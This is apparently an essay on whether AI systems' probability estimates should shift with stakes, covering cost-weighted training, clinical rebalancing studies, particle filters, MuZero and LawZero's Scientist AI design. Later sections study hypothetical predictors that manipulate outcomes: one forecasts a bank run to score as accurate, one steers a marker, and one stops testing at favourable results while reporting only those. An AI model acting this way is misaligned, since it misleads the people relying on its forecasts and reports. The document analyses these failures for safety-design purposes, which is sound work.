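Ma and Valton argue that the beliefs of AI systems should be subject to both pragmatic and moral encroachment, meaning that a system needs more evidence before it should form or output a belief when more is at stake. One of their examples is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. It gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman whose only earlier offences were four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted armed robbery. Ma and Valton think the score itself wronged Borden. They suggest that COMPAS might have produced less biased and possibly more accurate scores if it had accounted for the consequences for sentencing and the danger of discrimination.

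If COMPAS gave the wrong weight to the two criminal records, its scores should change, but they would be just as inaccurate if no judge ever read them. Similarly, if police arrest people from one group more readily for the same conduct, that affects what we can infer from an arrest record, and the reason to adjust the probability is to make it more accurate.

The harm of an unjustly long sentence is a reason to require a higher probability of reoffending before imposing a long sentence. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that a defendant will reoffend. If a court considers it nine times worse to detain someone who would not have reoffended than to release someone who would, it should detain her only if the probability is above 90%, so it should release her. A programme that offers housing and work to people at risk might use the same estimate with a threshold of 20%, and would accept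 her. If the developers lowered the estimate to 10% to protect her from prison, she would lose her place on the programme.

Ma and Valton say, for example, that an algorithm that estimates the probability of terminal cancer should need more or stronger evidence than one that estimates the probability of a cold. They would also require a system that treats patients by itself to have more evidence than one that advises doctors.

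Telling a patient that she is dying requires stronger evidence than telling her that she has a cold, but a serious disease can also justify acting on weaker evidence. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, and the threshold is 5% for ordering a biopsy and 95% for telling her that she has cancer. A doctor might then order the biopsy without telling her that she has cancer. If the seriousness of cancer changed the probability itself, the probability would have to be lower for deciding whether to tell her and higher for deciding whether to order the biopsy. With separate thresholds, the doctor can use the same 10% for both decisions.

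Ma and Valton's demand for more evidence could also mean that the system should order another test before it reports anything, and a system with insulated beliefs can do that too. So both examples support using different thresholds, investigating further and sometimes reporting nothing, but neither gives a reason to report a different probability on the same evidence. Ma and Valton usually describe encroachment in terms of a threshold of evidence, and when they discuss allocating healthcare resources, they suggest raising that threshold for certain beliefs about people from underserved groups.

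*Stakes, Context, and AI* (2025), a conference talk, objects to designs that start from evidence and add moral considerations afterwards. According to its abstract, such systems treat those considerations as "secondary disclaimers", and people who rely on the systems may lose practice at judgements in which values matter. A threshold determines what the system does, so it is more than a disclaimer. The worry about practice is serious if developers choose the threshold and the doctor sees only the verdict, but less so if the doctor receives the probability and has to weigh the harms herself.

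### How cost-weighted training changes a probability

Developers often account for how bad each kind of error is when they train a system, instead of in its decision rule. Suppose missing a disease is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can weight each sick patient 19 times as heavily as each healthy one in training. The system will then miss fewer sick patients, but the numbers it reports will no longer be the probabilities of disease.

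Consider a group of patients who look identical to the system, a fraction p of whom have the disease. The system reports the same number, q, for all of them, and its training uses the common logarithmic loss with weight w on the sick patients. Its average loss is

−w × p × ln(q) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − q).

The loss is smallest where w × p / q = (1 − p) / (1 − q), which gives

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

For p = 0.05 and w = 19, the numerator is 0.95 and the denominator is 0.95 + 0.95. Training has multiplied the reported odds of disease by 19, so the system reports a 50% chance of disease for patients whose actual chance is 5%.

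| True probability | Reported with w = 19 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 95% |
| 100% | 100% |

Anyone who knows w can undo the change with

p = q / (q + w × (1 − q)).

A reported 50% then becomes 0.5 / (0.5 + 9.5) = 5%. *Misaligned by Design* (2025) gives a more general inversion that also covers more than two categories. It notes that the calibration of the recovered probabilities must still be checked against data, since the algebra can't correct errors the system would have made without weights.

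The weighted system can make good decisions. If a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treating a patient as sick is a 1/20, or 5%, chance of disease. Applying the usual 50% cut-off to the weighted output selects exactly the same patients. But a doctor who reads that output as a probability and applies her own 5% threshold to it uses the 19-to-1 weighting twice. She will treat everyone whose true chance of disease is above about 0.28%, as though a missed case were 19 squared, or 361, times as bad as a false alarm.

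*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) recommends training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards. Elkan derives a rule for changing the proportion of negative examples so that a standard learning method, which uses a threshold of 50%, acts as if it had a different one. For a threshold of 5%, the developer keeps one negative example in 19, which has the same effect as giving the positives a weight of 19. But Elkan argues that this rebalancing does little to improve what two common kinds of learning method learn. A Bayesian classifier models the sick and the healthy separately, so changing their proportions alters only its estimate of how common the disease is. A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, and the selection of those questions depends only slightly on the proportions, or not at all under one criterion.

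Costs can also differ from case to case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a fraudulent card payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns it 2%. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance. For a payment of x dollars, the bank should therefore refuse if the probability of fraud is at least

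(20 + 0.02x) / (40 + 1.02x).

The threshold is about 40% for a $10 payment, 15% for $100 and 2.3% for $5,000. No single training weight fits all three, but one well-calibrated probability works with any of these thresholds. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) adds that adjustments after training suit costs that are unknown in advance or change over time, and models that are too expensive to retrain.

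### What happened in clinical models

Medical researchers have often rebalanced their data for a different reason. When few patients have a disease, a model can be highly accurate by predicting that nobody has it. To prevent this, researchers may remove records of healthy patients (undersampling), duplicate records of sick ones (oversampling), or create synthetic records of sick patients by interpolating between real ones (SMOTE).

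van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three on records of 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian or nearby tumour, about a fifth of which were malignant. They trained logistic regression models, which add up weighted risk factors, to predict malignancy from a woman's age, the size of the tumour and the number of small growths on it. Rebalancing hardly affected how well the models ranked malignant tumours above benign ones, but it made them greatly overestimate the risk.

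The size of the overestimate fits the formula. The training data contained 518 malignant and 2,177 benign tumours, so balancing them is equivalent to giving each malignant one a weight of about 4.2. The measured errors correspond to odds 3.7 to 4.5 times too high. At a weight of 4.2, a woman with a 20% chance of cancer would appear to have a 51% chance, and her doctor might refer her for specialist surgery she doesn't need.

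Lowering the threshold achieved what rebalancing was meant to do. With a threshold of 50%, the standard model trained on the original data caught only 31% of the cancers in the test set and cleared 96% of the benign tumours. A threshold of 19.2%, the share of cancers in the training data, gave about the same balance as rebalancing, with 69% to 75% of cancers caught and 74% to 78% of benign tumours cleared. In simulations with other data, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that a simple correction after training almost always removed the average overestimate.

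Their study covered only logistic regression, but Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the result in *Tipping the Balance*. They retrained several kinds of models, including neural networks and tree-based methods, on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. Rebalancing generally made the probabilities less accurate and didn't reliably improve the ranking of patients. In the one clear exception, undersampling improved the ranking of intensive-care cases by their risk of low blood sugar but increased the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.016 to 0.118.

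Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found smaller effects in two tree-based methods on five public datasets. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies rose from 5.2 percentage points to 6.1 with SMOTE and 18.6 with undersampling. Weights alone raised it to only 5.8, far less than the formula might suggest. One likely reason is that Liu's random forests kept splitting the training data until nearly every final group contained only sick or only healthy patients. A weight has no effect on a group with a true probability of 0% or 100%, as the first and last rows of the table show.

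Liu also found that the algebraic correction for undersampling doesn't work for SMOTE. The correction assumes that rebalancing changes only how common sick patients are, but SMOTE's invented patients also change what sick patients look like in the data. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on real cases held back from training reduced the gap to between 2.1 and 2.5 points, smaller than the original models' gap. However, in a 2025 simulation study summarised by Andersen and colleagues, Carriero and colleagues found that standard recalibration did not fully repair the damage. Andersen and colleagues recommend training on the original data where possible and using the threshold to set the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

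## When limited memory and computing power favour attention to stakes

Elkan's advice to train on the data as they are and apply the costs afterwards assumes that the system can keep track of everything the costs might make important, but no person or program has enough memory and computing power for that. A hospital system can't track every way a prescription could go wrong, and the stakes are a good guide to which ones it should spend time and memory on. This is the strongest practical argument against insulating beliefs completely.

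### Full belief as a shortcut

Ross and Schroeder (2011), in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*, start from this limit. Their character Renzo has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and will get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he would also pay a $5 late fine. Broadway costs him $4.50 on average, so he takes the express.

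Renzo has ignored, among other things, a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the scanner rejects his ticket and he has to buy another. Including it would double the outcomes he has to consider from four to eight, but would change the two average costs only to $4.5002 and $3.0003. With ten such possibilities, he would have 4,096 outcomes to consider and wouldn't finish before the shop closed. He can't first work out which possibilities are safe to ignore, because that calculation would have to include them all.

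Ross and Schroeder conclude that people need automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain claims as true, and that fully believing a claim is at least partly a matter of having such a disposition. High stakes can override this disposition. In their version of the peanut-allergy case, Sarah gives most guests sandwiches that a friend told her are almond butter, but considers the chance of a mix-up and gives her allergic nephew tuna. On this account, she still believes that the sandwiches are almond butter, but for the moment she doesn't reason from that belief.

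Ross and Schroeder argue against a rival account, on which believing a claim means having a credence in it that is high enough for the choices at hand. Suppose Stella is extremely confident that steel is stronger than Styrofoam, but not confident enough to bet her life on it for a penny. On the rival account, she would stop believing it as soon as someone offered her that bet, which Ross and Schroeder find implausible. It would also be wasteful, since she would have to form the belief again once the offer was gone.

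Weatherson (2024), whose earlier work they had criticised, accepts several of their criticisms in *Belief*, a chapter of his book on knowledge, but still says that Stella loses her belief. He thinks that believing a claim means being willing to take it as given, and that a believer must answer any question she is currently interested in as she would if the claim were given. Stella should accept the bet given that steel is stronger, but should refuse it without that assumption, so on his view she doesn't believe that steel is stronger.

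He also argues that it is worse to say Stella still believes steel is stronger. If she does, and she knows the terms of the bet, she should infer that accepting will win her a penny and cost her nothing. She would like a penny, yet she refuses. Ross and Schroeder could reply that the override also blocks this inference, because the inference relies on a claim she has stopped treating as true. Weatherson would count that as a reason to say she has stopped believing the claim.

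Ramsey described beliefs as maps by which we steer, and Weatherson points out that people use different maps for different trips. A street directory of Melbourne is fine for driving but nearly useless on a hiking trail. Credences can still serve whatever ends we turn out to have, as Stalnaker wanted, even as we gain and lose full beliefs. Neither side of the debate needs the credence to change.

An override for high-stakes cases is hard to engineer because it has to work without the system first examining every possibility it normally ignores. If a pharmacy program has deleted the small chance that a label is wrong, it may fail to detect cases where a wrong label would kill someone. It needs to keep at least that probability, or a record of which assumptions to recheck when a life is at risk.

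### Accepting a claim without believing it

Sarah's caution can also be described without letting the stakes affect any kind of belief. Bratman (1992) argues in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context* that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another, even though belief in the claim is the same in both.

In one of his examples, which Paglieri quotes at length in *Acceptance as Conditional Disposition*, a man must decide whether he can afford a whole construction project at once. Each subcontractor can give him only a range of possible costs. He plans as though every cost will be at the top of its range, but if someone offered him a bet on the actual total, he would guess differently. Suppose each of four subcontractors will charge between $8,000 and $12,000, with every amount equally likely and the four charges independent. He budgets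 $48,000 but would bet on about $40,000. The chance that the total exceeds $46,000 is about 0.3%, so a man who believed the total would be $48,000 would be badly miscalibrated.

*Imprecise Credences and Acceptance* (Lennertz 2022) quotes Bratman's list of differences between belief and acceptance. Belief aims at truth, doesn't depend on context, is not normally under our direct control, and should fit with our other beliefs. Acceptance can respond to practical considerations, vary with context and be a matter of choice, and what someone accepts in one context need not fit with what they accept in another. Cohen, who draws a similar distinction, adds that belief comes in degrees while acceptance is all or nothing. In his example, a lawyer accepts for professional purposes that a client is innocent, whatever the lawyer believes.

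People can accept probabilities too. Lennertz imagines someone whose weather models support a chance of rain somewhere between 51.073% and 54.924%. When deciding whether to carry a heavy umbrella on a hike, she can reasonably use 50%, because the arithmetic is easier and the difference won't matter.

Paglieri thinks that acceptance is unnecessary here because the beliefs and goals of the man with the construction project already explain his caution, as they would in an expected-utility calculation. The man believes that the highest costs are unlikely but possible, and he wants to avoid financial trouble. But to do the calculation, he would have to work out how likely each total is and how bad each shortfall would be. If he accepts the highest figures, he only has to add them up. That saving in effort matters for the agents Bratman has in mind, agents "with serious resource limitations".

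Weatherson would count many acceptances as beliefs that are highly sensitive to interests. A program can avoid this dispute by storing both figures, $40,000 as its estimate and $48,000 as an assumption for this budget only. When a tax adviser later asks what the work will probably cost, the program can answer $40,000.

### Looking harder at dangerous possibilities

A robot that estimates its position from noisy sensors can't store a probability for every place it might be. Many robots instead use a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses, called particles, about where the robot is. At each step, the filter moves each particle to match the robot's movement, weights it by how well it predicts the latest sensor readings, and draws a new set of particles in proportion to the weights. The share of particles in a given area then approximates the probability that the robot is there.

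Rare states often get no particles. If a dangerous state has a probability of 0.001, the chance that 100 independently sampled particles all miss it is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A planner that relies on those particles will usually behave as though the danger did not exist.

In *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters*, Thrun, Langford and Verma instead draw each state in proportion to its probability multiplied by a measure of risk. If the dangerous state counts as about 250 times as risky as the others, it gets about a fifth of the samples. Importance sampling, a standard statistical method, can then recover the original probability. It weights each sample by the state's true probability divided by the filter's probability of drawing it.

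| | Dangerous state | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Samples out of 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Weight of each sample | 0.001 / 0.2 = 0.005 | 0.999 / 0.8 ≈ 1.249 |
| Total weight | 0.1 | 99.9 |

The dangerous state has 0.1 of a total weight of 100, so the estimate is still 0.001. The number of dangerous samples will vary around 20, but the standard deviation of the estimate is only about 0.0002. With ordinary sampling, the estimate is usually 0 and occasionally 0.01 or more, with a standard deviation of about 0.003. Taking extra samples of the dangerous state because of its stakes therefore makes the robot's belief more accurate.

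Thrun and colleagues define the risk of a state as how much worse a robot can expect to do from then on if it has lost track of its state than if it knows its state well. They assume that a robot that has lost track chooses its actions somewhere between randomly and as badly as possible.

Thrun and colleagues tested the method with data from Pearl, a robot at a home for elderly people in Pennsylvania. Pearl had to stay out of parts of a crowded dining room where it might hurt someone. They in effect moved the robot to an unknown place and counted how many sensor readings it needed to find its position again. At three high-risk locations, the new filter reduced the average from 120 to 89, from 301 to 203, and from 63 to 53. A simple planner broke the safety boundaries 57 times on average with the new filter and 96 times with an ordinary one. In a second test, on simulated data from a rover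 with faulty wheels, the new filter made almost no errors with 1,000 samples, while the ordinary one still made some with 100,000. They had tuned the losses by hand for that test.

The planner in the first test acted only on the most likely position, so the result measures safety, not the accuracy of the probabilities. The paper doesn't describe dividing the risk back out. If another program took the raw share of samples as a probability, it would treat a 0.1% danger as a 20% one. Multiplying that figure by the harm an accident would cause would count the danger twice, as can happen with a cost-weighted model's output.

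### When there are only a few samples

The correction works well with 100 samples but badly with one. A filter can usually compute the probabilities only up to a constant factor, so it divides each weight by the sum of all the weights. If the robot can draw only one sample, it divides that sample's weight by itself and gets 1, whatever the weight was. One time in five the sample will be the dangerous state, and the robot will then give that state a probability of 1. Its average estimate is therefore 0.2 instead of 0.001. With 100 samples the average is about 0.00101.

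Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making*, suggest that people are often in the first position. Imagining an outcome takes time, so a person may have to decide after imagining only a few. In their model, which they call utility-weighted sampling, an outcome comes to mind with a probability proportional to

(probability of the outcome) × (size of the gain or loss).

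The person then weights each imagined outcome by one divided by the size of its gain or loss, to correct for having oversampled the extreme ones.

Russian roulette shows why this might be a good policy. Suppose surviving a round is worth 1, for the thrill, and dying is worth minus a billion. The probability of dying is one in six. Someone who imagined outcomes at their true frequencies would need to imagine 51 to be at least 99.99% sure of thinking of death and declining to play. With utility-weighted sampling, one is enough. But a person who has imagined only death will value the game at minus a billion, when its true expected value is about minus 167 million. Lieder and colleagues accept this bias because the estimates vary much less by chance and the decision is still right.

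The same bias should affect people's estimates of how common things are. Lieder and colleagues asked 100 people, 22 of whom they excluded for failing attention checks, how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and paid a bonus for accuracy. The more extreme people thought an event was, the more they tended to overestimate its frequency, with a rank correlation of 0.46 across 37 events. They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%, and underestimated the number of people who had moved home by 52%. Memory for extreme events could explain this, but so could news coverage. In earlier research that Lieder and colleagues mention, people overestimated causes of death more when those causes got more media coverage.

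If the model is right, attention to stakes helps people make quick and usually sensible decisions but distorts their beliefs about how often events happen. The distortion becomes a problem when someone uses the same estimate for another decision. A person who vividly remembers plane crashes may be wise to check the emergency exits, but she would be a poor judge of what to charge for flight insurance. A computer that can draw thousands of samples has less need to accept this distortion. It can also keep a plain count of how often each event happened and use the extreme cases only to decide what to simulate next.

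### Models built for one purpose

Particle filters start with a model of how the world behaves. A system often has to learn that model, and if its memory is limited, the model will leave things out. In reinforcement learning, the usual method is maximum likelihood, which chooses the model that gives the highest probability to what the system has observed. Such a model may use much of its capacity to predict the wallpaper's pattern when the system only needs to find the door.

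Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, propose to judge a model by the calculations that a planner will make with it. A planner evaluates a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, by repeatedly computing

expected immediate reward + γ × expected value of the next state,

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and a given set of ways to value states, if this calculation always gives the same answer with either model.

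Suppose a medicine leads to full recovery in 20% of patients, partial recovery in 50% and no improvement in 30%, and that these outcomes are worth 10, 4 and 0. The expected value is 0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 0 = 4. A simpler model that predicts partial recovery for everyone also gives 4, so it is value equivalent to the truth for this calculation, although its probabilities are badly wrong.

Now suppose that for some patients the medicine has the same effects, but failing to improve is fatal and worth −100. The true expected value for them is 2 + 2 − 30 = −26, but the simple model still gives 4 and recommends the medicine. The model left out the 30% chance of failing to improve because it didn't matter under the old stakes.

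But if a model has to give the right answer under both sets of values, its probabilities must be 20%, 50% and 30%, because only these match both expected values and add up to 1. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that adding policies and ways of valuing states shrinks the set of value-equivalent models until only the true model remains. So the more varied an agent's goals are, the less it can gain by fitting its model of the world to any one of them.

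They also prove that even when a limited class of models contains one that gives exactly the right values, maximum likelihood can select one that does not. This supports tailoring a model to its use when capacity is scarce and the use is fixed. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise describes the ability of such models to ignore whatever is unrelated to the task as an advantage.

The best-known system of this kind is MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) argues against learning the model separately from planning, because the agent then can't adjust the model to make planning work well, and errors may compound as the agent plans further ahead. MuZero turns its observations into an internal state, simulates a series of actions, and searches through the results. As *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised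 World Models* (2021) explains, its training loss adds up the errors in the predicted reward, value and policy at each simulated step.

No term in that loss rewards MuZero's model for predicting future observations. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added such a term and found that the model became slightly more accurate, but MuZero behaved much as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes the system's main idea as learning the quantities that matter for planning, without trying to reconstruct its observations perfectly.

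The weakness appears when MuZero uses its model for something it was not trained on. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that the model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly, which limits how much planning can improve on what the system already does. MuZero partly avoids the problem because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. The experiments changed the policy but not the goal. A new goal could be harder still, since the model's internal state may lack the facts that goal depends on.

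### Training a predictor on its decisions

Decision-focused learning applies a similar idea to a single prediction. The developer connects the predictor to the decision rule and trains the predictor to reduce losses from the resulting decisions, whether or not its predictions are accurate.

Suppose a medicine is safe with probabilities of 0.20, 0.90 and 0.99 for three equally large groups of patients, and a model can store only two probabilities. If the developer trains the model to minimise squared error, it will merge the second and third groups, which are the most alike, and report 0.945 for both. Training it on decisions can give a different result. If giving the medicine when it is unsafe is 19 times as bad as withholding it when it is safe, the threshold for giving it is 0.95. The model then does best by separating the third group from the other two, for which it might report the average,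 0.55.

With 100 patients in each group, a correct recommendation worth 1 and an error costing L, the total gains are as follows.

| Training | Reported probabilities | Gain at L = 19 | Gain at L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 0.20, 0.945, 0.945 | 0 | 178 |
| For decisions at L = 19 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.99 | 80 | 118 |

At the stakes it was trained for, the second model gains 80, while the first recommends the medicine to no one. When the loss from an error is only 1, the threshold falls to 0.50, and the second model recommends the medicine to everyone, including the first group, most of whom it would harm. A model that could store three numbers would gain 80 at the original stakes and 178 at the lower ones. The advantage of training on decisions thus comes from limited memory, and this training leads to worse recommendations when the stakes change.

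Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues proposed a joint objective for reinforcement learning, which trains the model and the policy to increase the same score. It favours optimistic models. A one-step version of the mathematics shows why. Let P be the true probabilities, Q the model's, and R a positive reward. The score is

(expected value of ln R under Q) − (relative entropy of Q with respect to P).

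The Q that maximises this score is proportional to P × R, which is the exponential tilt again, with ln R as the utility. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of a reward of 50 and otherwise earns 1. Under the best Q, the probability of the large reward is 0.5/1.49, or about 34%.

The action is still ranked correctly. Its highest possible score is the logarithm of 1.49, its true expected reward, so the system would choose it over a guaranteed reward of 1.4 but not over a guaranteed 1.6. The model's overestimate of success exactly offsets the caution that the logarithm introduces. But the 34% is useful only inside this calculation. If an engineer used it to estimate how often the action succeeds, or another program combined it with ordinary rewards, they would be using a probability 34 times too high.

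A developer with enough memory and computing power can avoid these problems by first training a general model for accuracy and then using it to plan, as in proposals such as Scientist AI. Developers who lack those resources could at least record which goals shaped a model, and test it again before using it for other goals.

### When to stop looking for evidence

Even a system with a perfect model has to decide when to stop gathering evidence. High stakes can justify another test, but the choice of when to stop can also skew what the system believes, especially if it stops only when the results are welcome.

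Suppose a medicine has a 50% chance of being safe. A test gives a favourable result for 80% of safe medicines and 20% of unsafe ones, and repeated tests are independent. One system always runs two tests. Another prefers to approve the medicine, so it stops if the first test is favourable and runs a second only if it isn't.

| Final credence that the medicine is safe | Always two tests | Stop at good news |
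|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 34% of cases | never |
| 0.80 | never | 50% of cases |
| 0.50 | 32% of cases | 16% of cases |
| 0.06 | 34% of cases | 34% of cases |

Both systems update correctly and are well calibrated, and each has an average final credence of 0.50, the same as at the start. But in half of all cases the second system concludes that the medicine is probably safe, compared with about a third for the first. When the medicine is unsafe, the second system reaches that conclusion 20% of the time, compared with 4% for the first.

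If approving an unsafe medicine loses 3 times what approving a safe one gains, the decision threshold is 0.75, and the second system approves the medicine after one favourable test. It gains 0.10 per medicine on average, while the first system gains 0.26. The second system runs another test only after an unfavourable result, when a second test can raise its credence only to 0.50, too low to change the decision. After a favourable result, a second test could stop it from approving an unsafe medicine. It would do better to stop testing when further results are unlikely to improve the decision enough to justify another test, whether the evidence so far is favourable or unfavourable.

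The harm is worse if the record omits the unwelcome results. Suppose the system runs up to five tests, stops at the first favourable one, and reports only that one. A doctor who knows how accurate the test is will put the chance that the medicine is safe at 80%. But an unsafe medicine has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five tests, so someone who knows the procedure but not the number of failures should put the chance at about 60%. The doctor calculated correctly, but her belief has still shifted in the direction that suits the system's goals.

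## AI designs that keep prediction apart from goals

The doctor's belief shifted because the same system gathered the evidence and preferred one of the answers. Some AI designs try to keep preferences from influencing beliefs by putting the two in separate components. In the simplest version, a world model predicts the possible outcomes of each available action, a second component scores how good each outcome would be, and a planner chooses the action with the highest expected score.

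Suppose a hospital's world model makes these predictions for a patient:

| | Full recovery | Partial recovery | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine A | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Medicine B | 0% | 80% | 20% |

If the three outcomes score 10, 4 and 0, medicine A has an expected score of 4 and B has 3.2, so the planner chooses A. For a patient who would suffer badly without an improvement, the hospital might lower the score for "no improvement" from 0 to −10 and leave all six probabilities unchanged. A then has an expected score of 1 and B has 1.2, so the planner chooses B.

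It can therefore change its goals without reteaching the system any facts, which a value-equivalent model might not allow. An auditor can also compare the 30% with outcomes for similar patients, rather than having to infer the system's beliefs from its choices, which may fit several combinations of beliefs and values.

The separation also removes the reward for convenient beliefs. If the hospital earned a fee for every prescription and trained a single network to maximise fees, training would favour any change that made the network rate medicines as safer. Training a world model only to match patients' records would not reward it for overestimating the medicines' safety.

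Putting the world model in its own component isn't enough, however, if the training contains a preference. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues say that a classifier trained with the ordinary logarithmic loss has no goal, but that one trained with double weight on one class has a preference, as would a disease detector trained with extra weight on sick patients.

### Learning facts from what people say

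Fornasiere and colleagues work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched it in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's proposed Scientist AI is built around a component called the Predictor, which takes a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and returns the probability that it is true. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how LawZero would train the Predictor and argue that the result would probably be safe.

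Most of the data an AI system can learn from is text, which people write to persuade, entertain or sell. A model trained to continue such text may learn to imitate the writers' goals. Bengio and colleagues would therefore sort the data before training. They would label direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems as facts, and almost everything else as communication acts, which record that a certain source made a certain statement at a certain time. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" would be recorded as the fact that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ said so in 2025.

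The Predictor still has to estimate whether the statement is true. Whenever a source asserts a claim, training must include the claim's truth among the possible explanations for the assertion. Suppose a medicine has a 50% chance of being safe, and its maker would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe and 90% of the time if it weren't. The maker's statement raises the probability that the medicine is safe only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51%. If an independent laboratory would call it safe 90% of the time if it were safe and 10% of the time if it weren't, the laboratory's statement would raise the probability from 50% to 90%.

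If the sorting lets a false claim into the data as a fact, the Predictor's target treats it as certain, and no contrary evidence can lower its probability. Bengio and colleagues expect rare errors of this kind and suggest data checks to catch them. They specify what the sorting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that results from updating a prior on all the data. In symbols,

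P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n),

where y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is a fixed dataset of n records and P_0 is the prior. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and might, for example, favour those with short descriptions. The training loss must be zero when the Predictor's answers match P_n and positive otherwise. No utilities appear in the formula, so the target is insulated from the stakes. It can still be wrong if the data are poor or the prior is bad. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "honest" in the sense that its answers don't serve any purpose beyond estimating the truth.

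### Predictions that affect their own truth

A predictor that aims only at accuracy might still have a reason to influence the world. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who plays for Brazil at the World Cup and has to predict the result. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly.

A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank's customers stay calm if the forecast puts its chance of failing below 50%, and the true chance is then 5%. If the forecast is 50% or more, they withdraw their money and the true chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be perfectly calibrated. But a forecast q that matches the true chance has an average squared error of q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for 5% and 0.0099 for 99%. A system rewarded for its accuracy after publication would therefore do better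 by forecasting 99% and causing the bank run.

Bengio and colleagues rule out such rewards by requiring consequence-invariant training. The training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions of the Predictor must not depend on what its published answers cause, or on what anyone expects or wants them to cause. The rule has to cover the choice between versions because engineers who kept the version with the best record last year might be keeping the one that caused the bank run. They can add last year's events to a new dataset and train again, provided the events are treated only as ordinary observations to explain.

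The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own forecasts. Engineers can ask how likely the bank is to fail if they publish 5%, and then ask again for 99%. They look for a forecast that remains correct once people have reacted to it, which means that

q = Q(y | x, publishing q),

where Q is the Predictor's answer. Here both 5% and 99% qualify. The program that surrounds the Predictor, called the Scaffold, must choose between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lower predicted harm. It would publish 5%. The facts alone don't determine which forecast to publish, so people's values have to.

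Sometimes no forecast would be right once published. Suppose the chance of a traffic jam on a road is 80%, but drops to 20% if the forecast is 50% or more, because drivers then avoid the road. The Scaffold can then publish the forecast that comes closest to being right, which is 50% and is off by 30 percentage points.

Such questions are also hard to answer accurately, and Fornasiere and colleagues say that doing so remains an open problem. If the regulator published a forecast of 5% last month, the records don't show what customers would have done after a forecast of 99%.

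### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues also express the absence of preferences as a symmetry. Imagine a way of exchanging possible futures, σ, that leaves the past alone and turns every event into one with the same prior probability. They prove that

P_n(σy | σx) = P_n(y | x).

A conditional probability is one prior probability divided by another, and the exchange changes neither. So if two futures differ only in which one somebody would like, the target must assign them the same probability.

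One of their examples shows what this excludes. A marker moves one step left or right along a line each turn, and the published forecast sets the chance of a step to the right, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. A predictor could steer the marker to +10 by forecasting 70% whenever the marker is to the left of +10 and 30% whenever it is to the right, and every forecast would be correct. A symmetric predictor could not do this, because left and right are mirror images here. If it forecasts a 70% chance of a step to the right at +5, it must forecast 30% at −5, but steering towards +10 requires forecasting 70% in both places.

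The symmetry doesn't prevent steering towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image. It also doesn't make a predictor accurate, since one that always answers 50% satisfies the symmetry. A partly trained Predictor will make lopsided errors, so Bengio and colleagues require the symmetry only of the training process. They admit that this is hard to certify from the system's behaviour, and that the exact relation between the symmetry and the simpler rule about training signals still needs work.

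### Where a judgement about harm enters

The Predictor would answer a question about making a poison as readily as one about rain. To prevent this, the Scaffold uses the Predictor as a guardrail. The designers describe a harmful event, H, and the Scaffold asks how likely H is if it releases an answer and how likely if it withholds it. It then calculates

logit Q(H | release) − logit Q(H | withhold),

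where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the difference reaches a chosen threshold, the Scaffold gives no answer.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would cause harm. If the chance of harm were 1% without an answer, answering would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.75. With a threshold of 0.1, the system would block that answer but allow an answer to a question about rain, which leaves the risk at 1%. The stakes affect whether the user sees the 55% estimate without changing the estimate.

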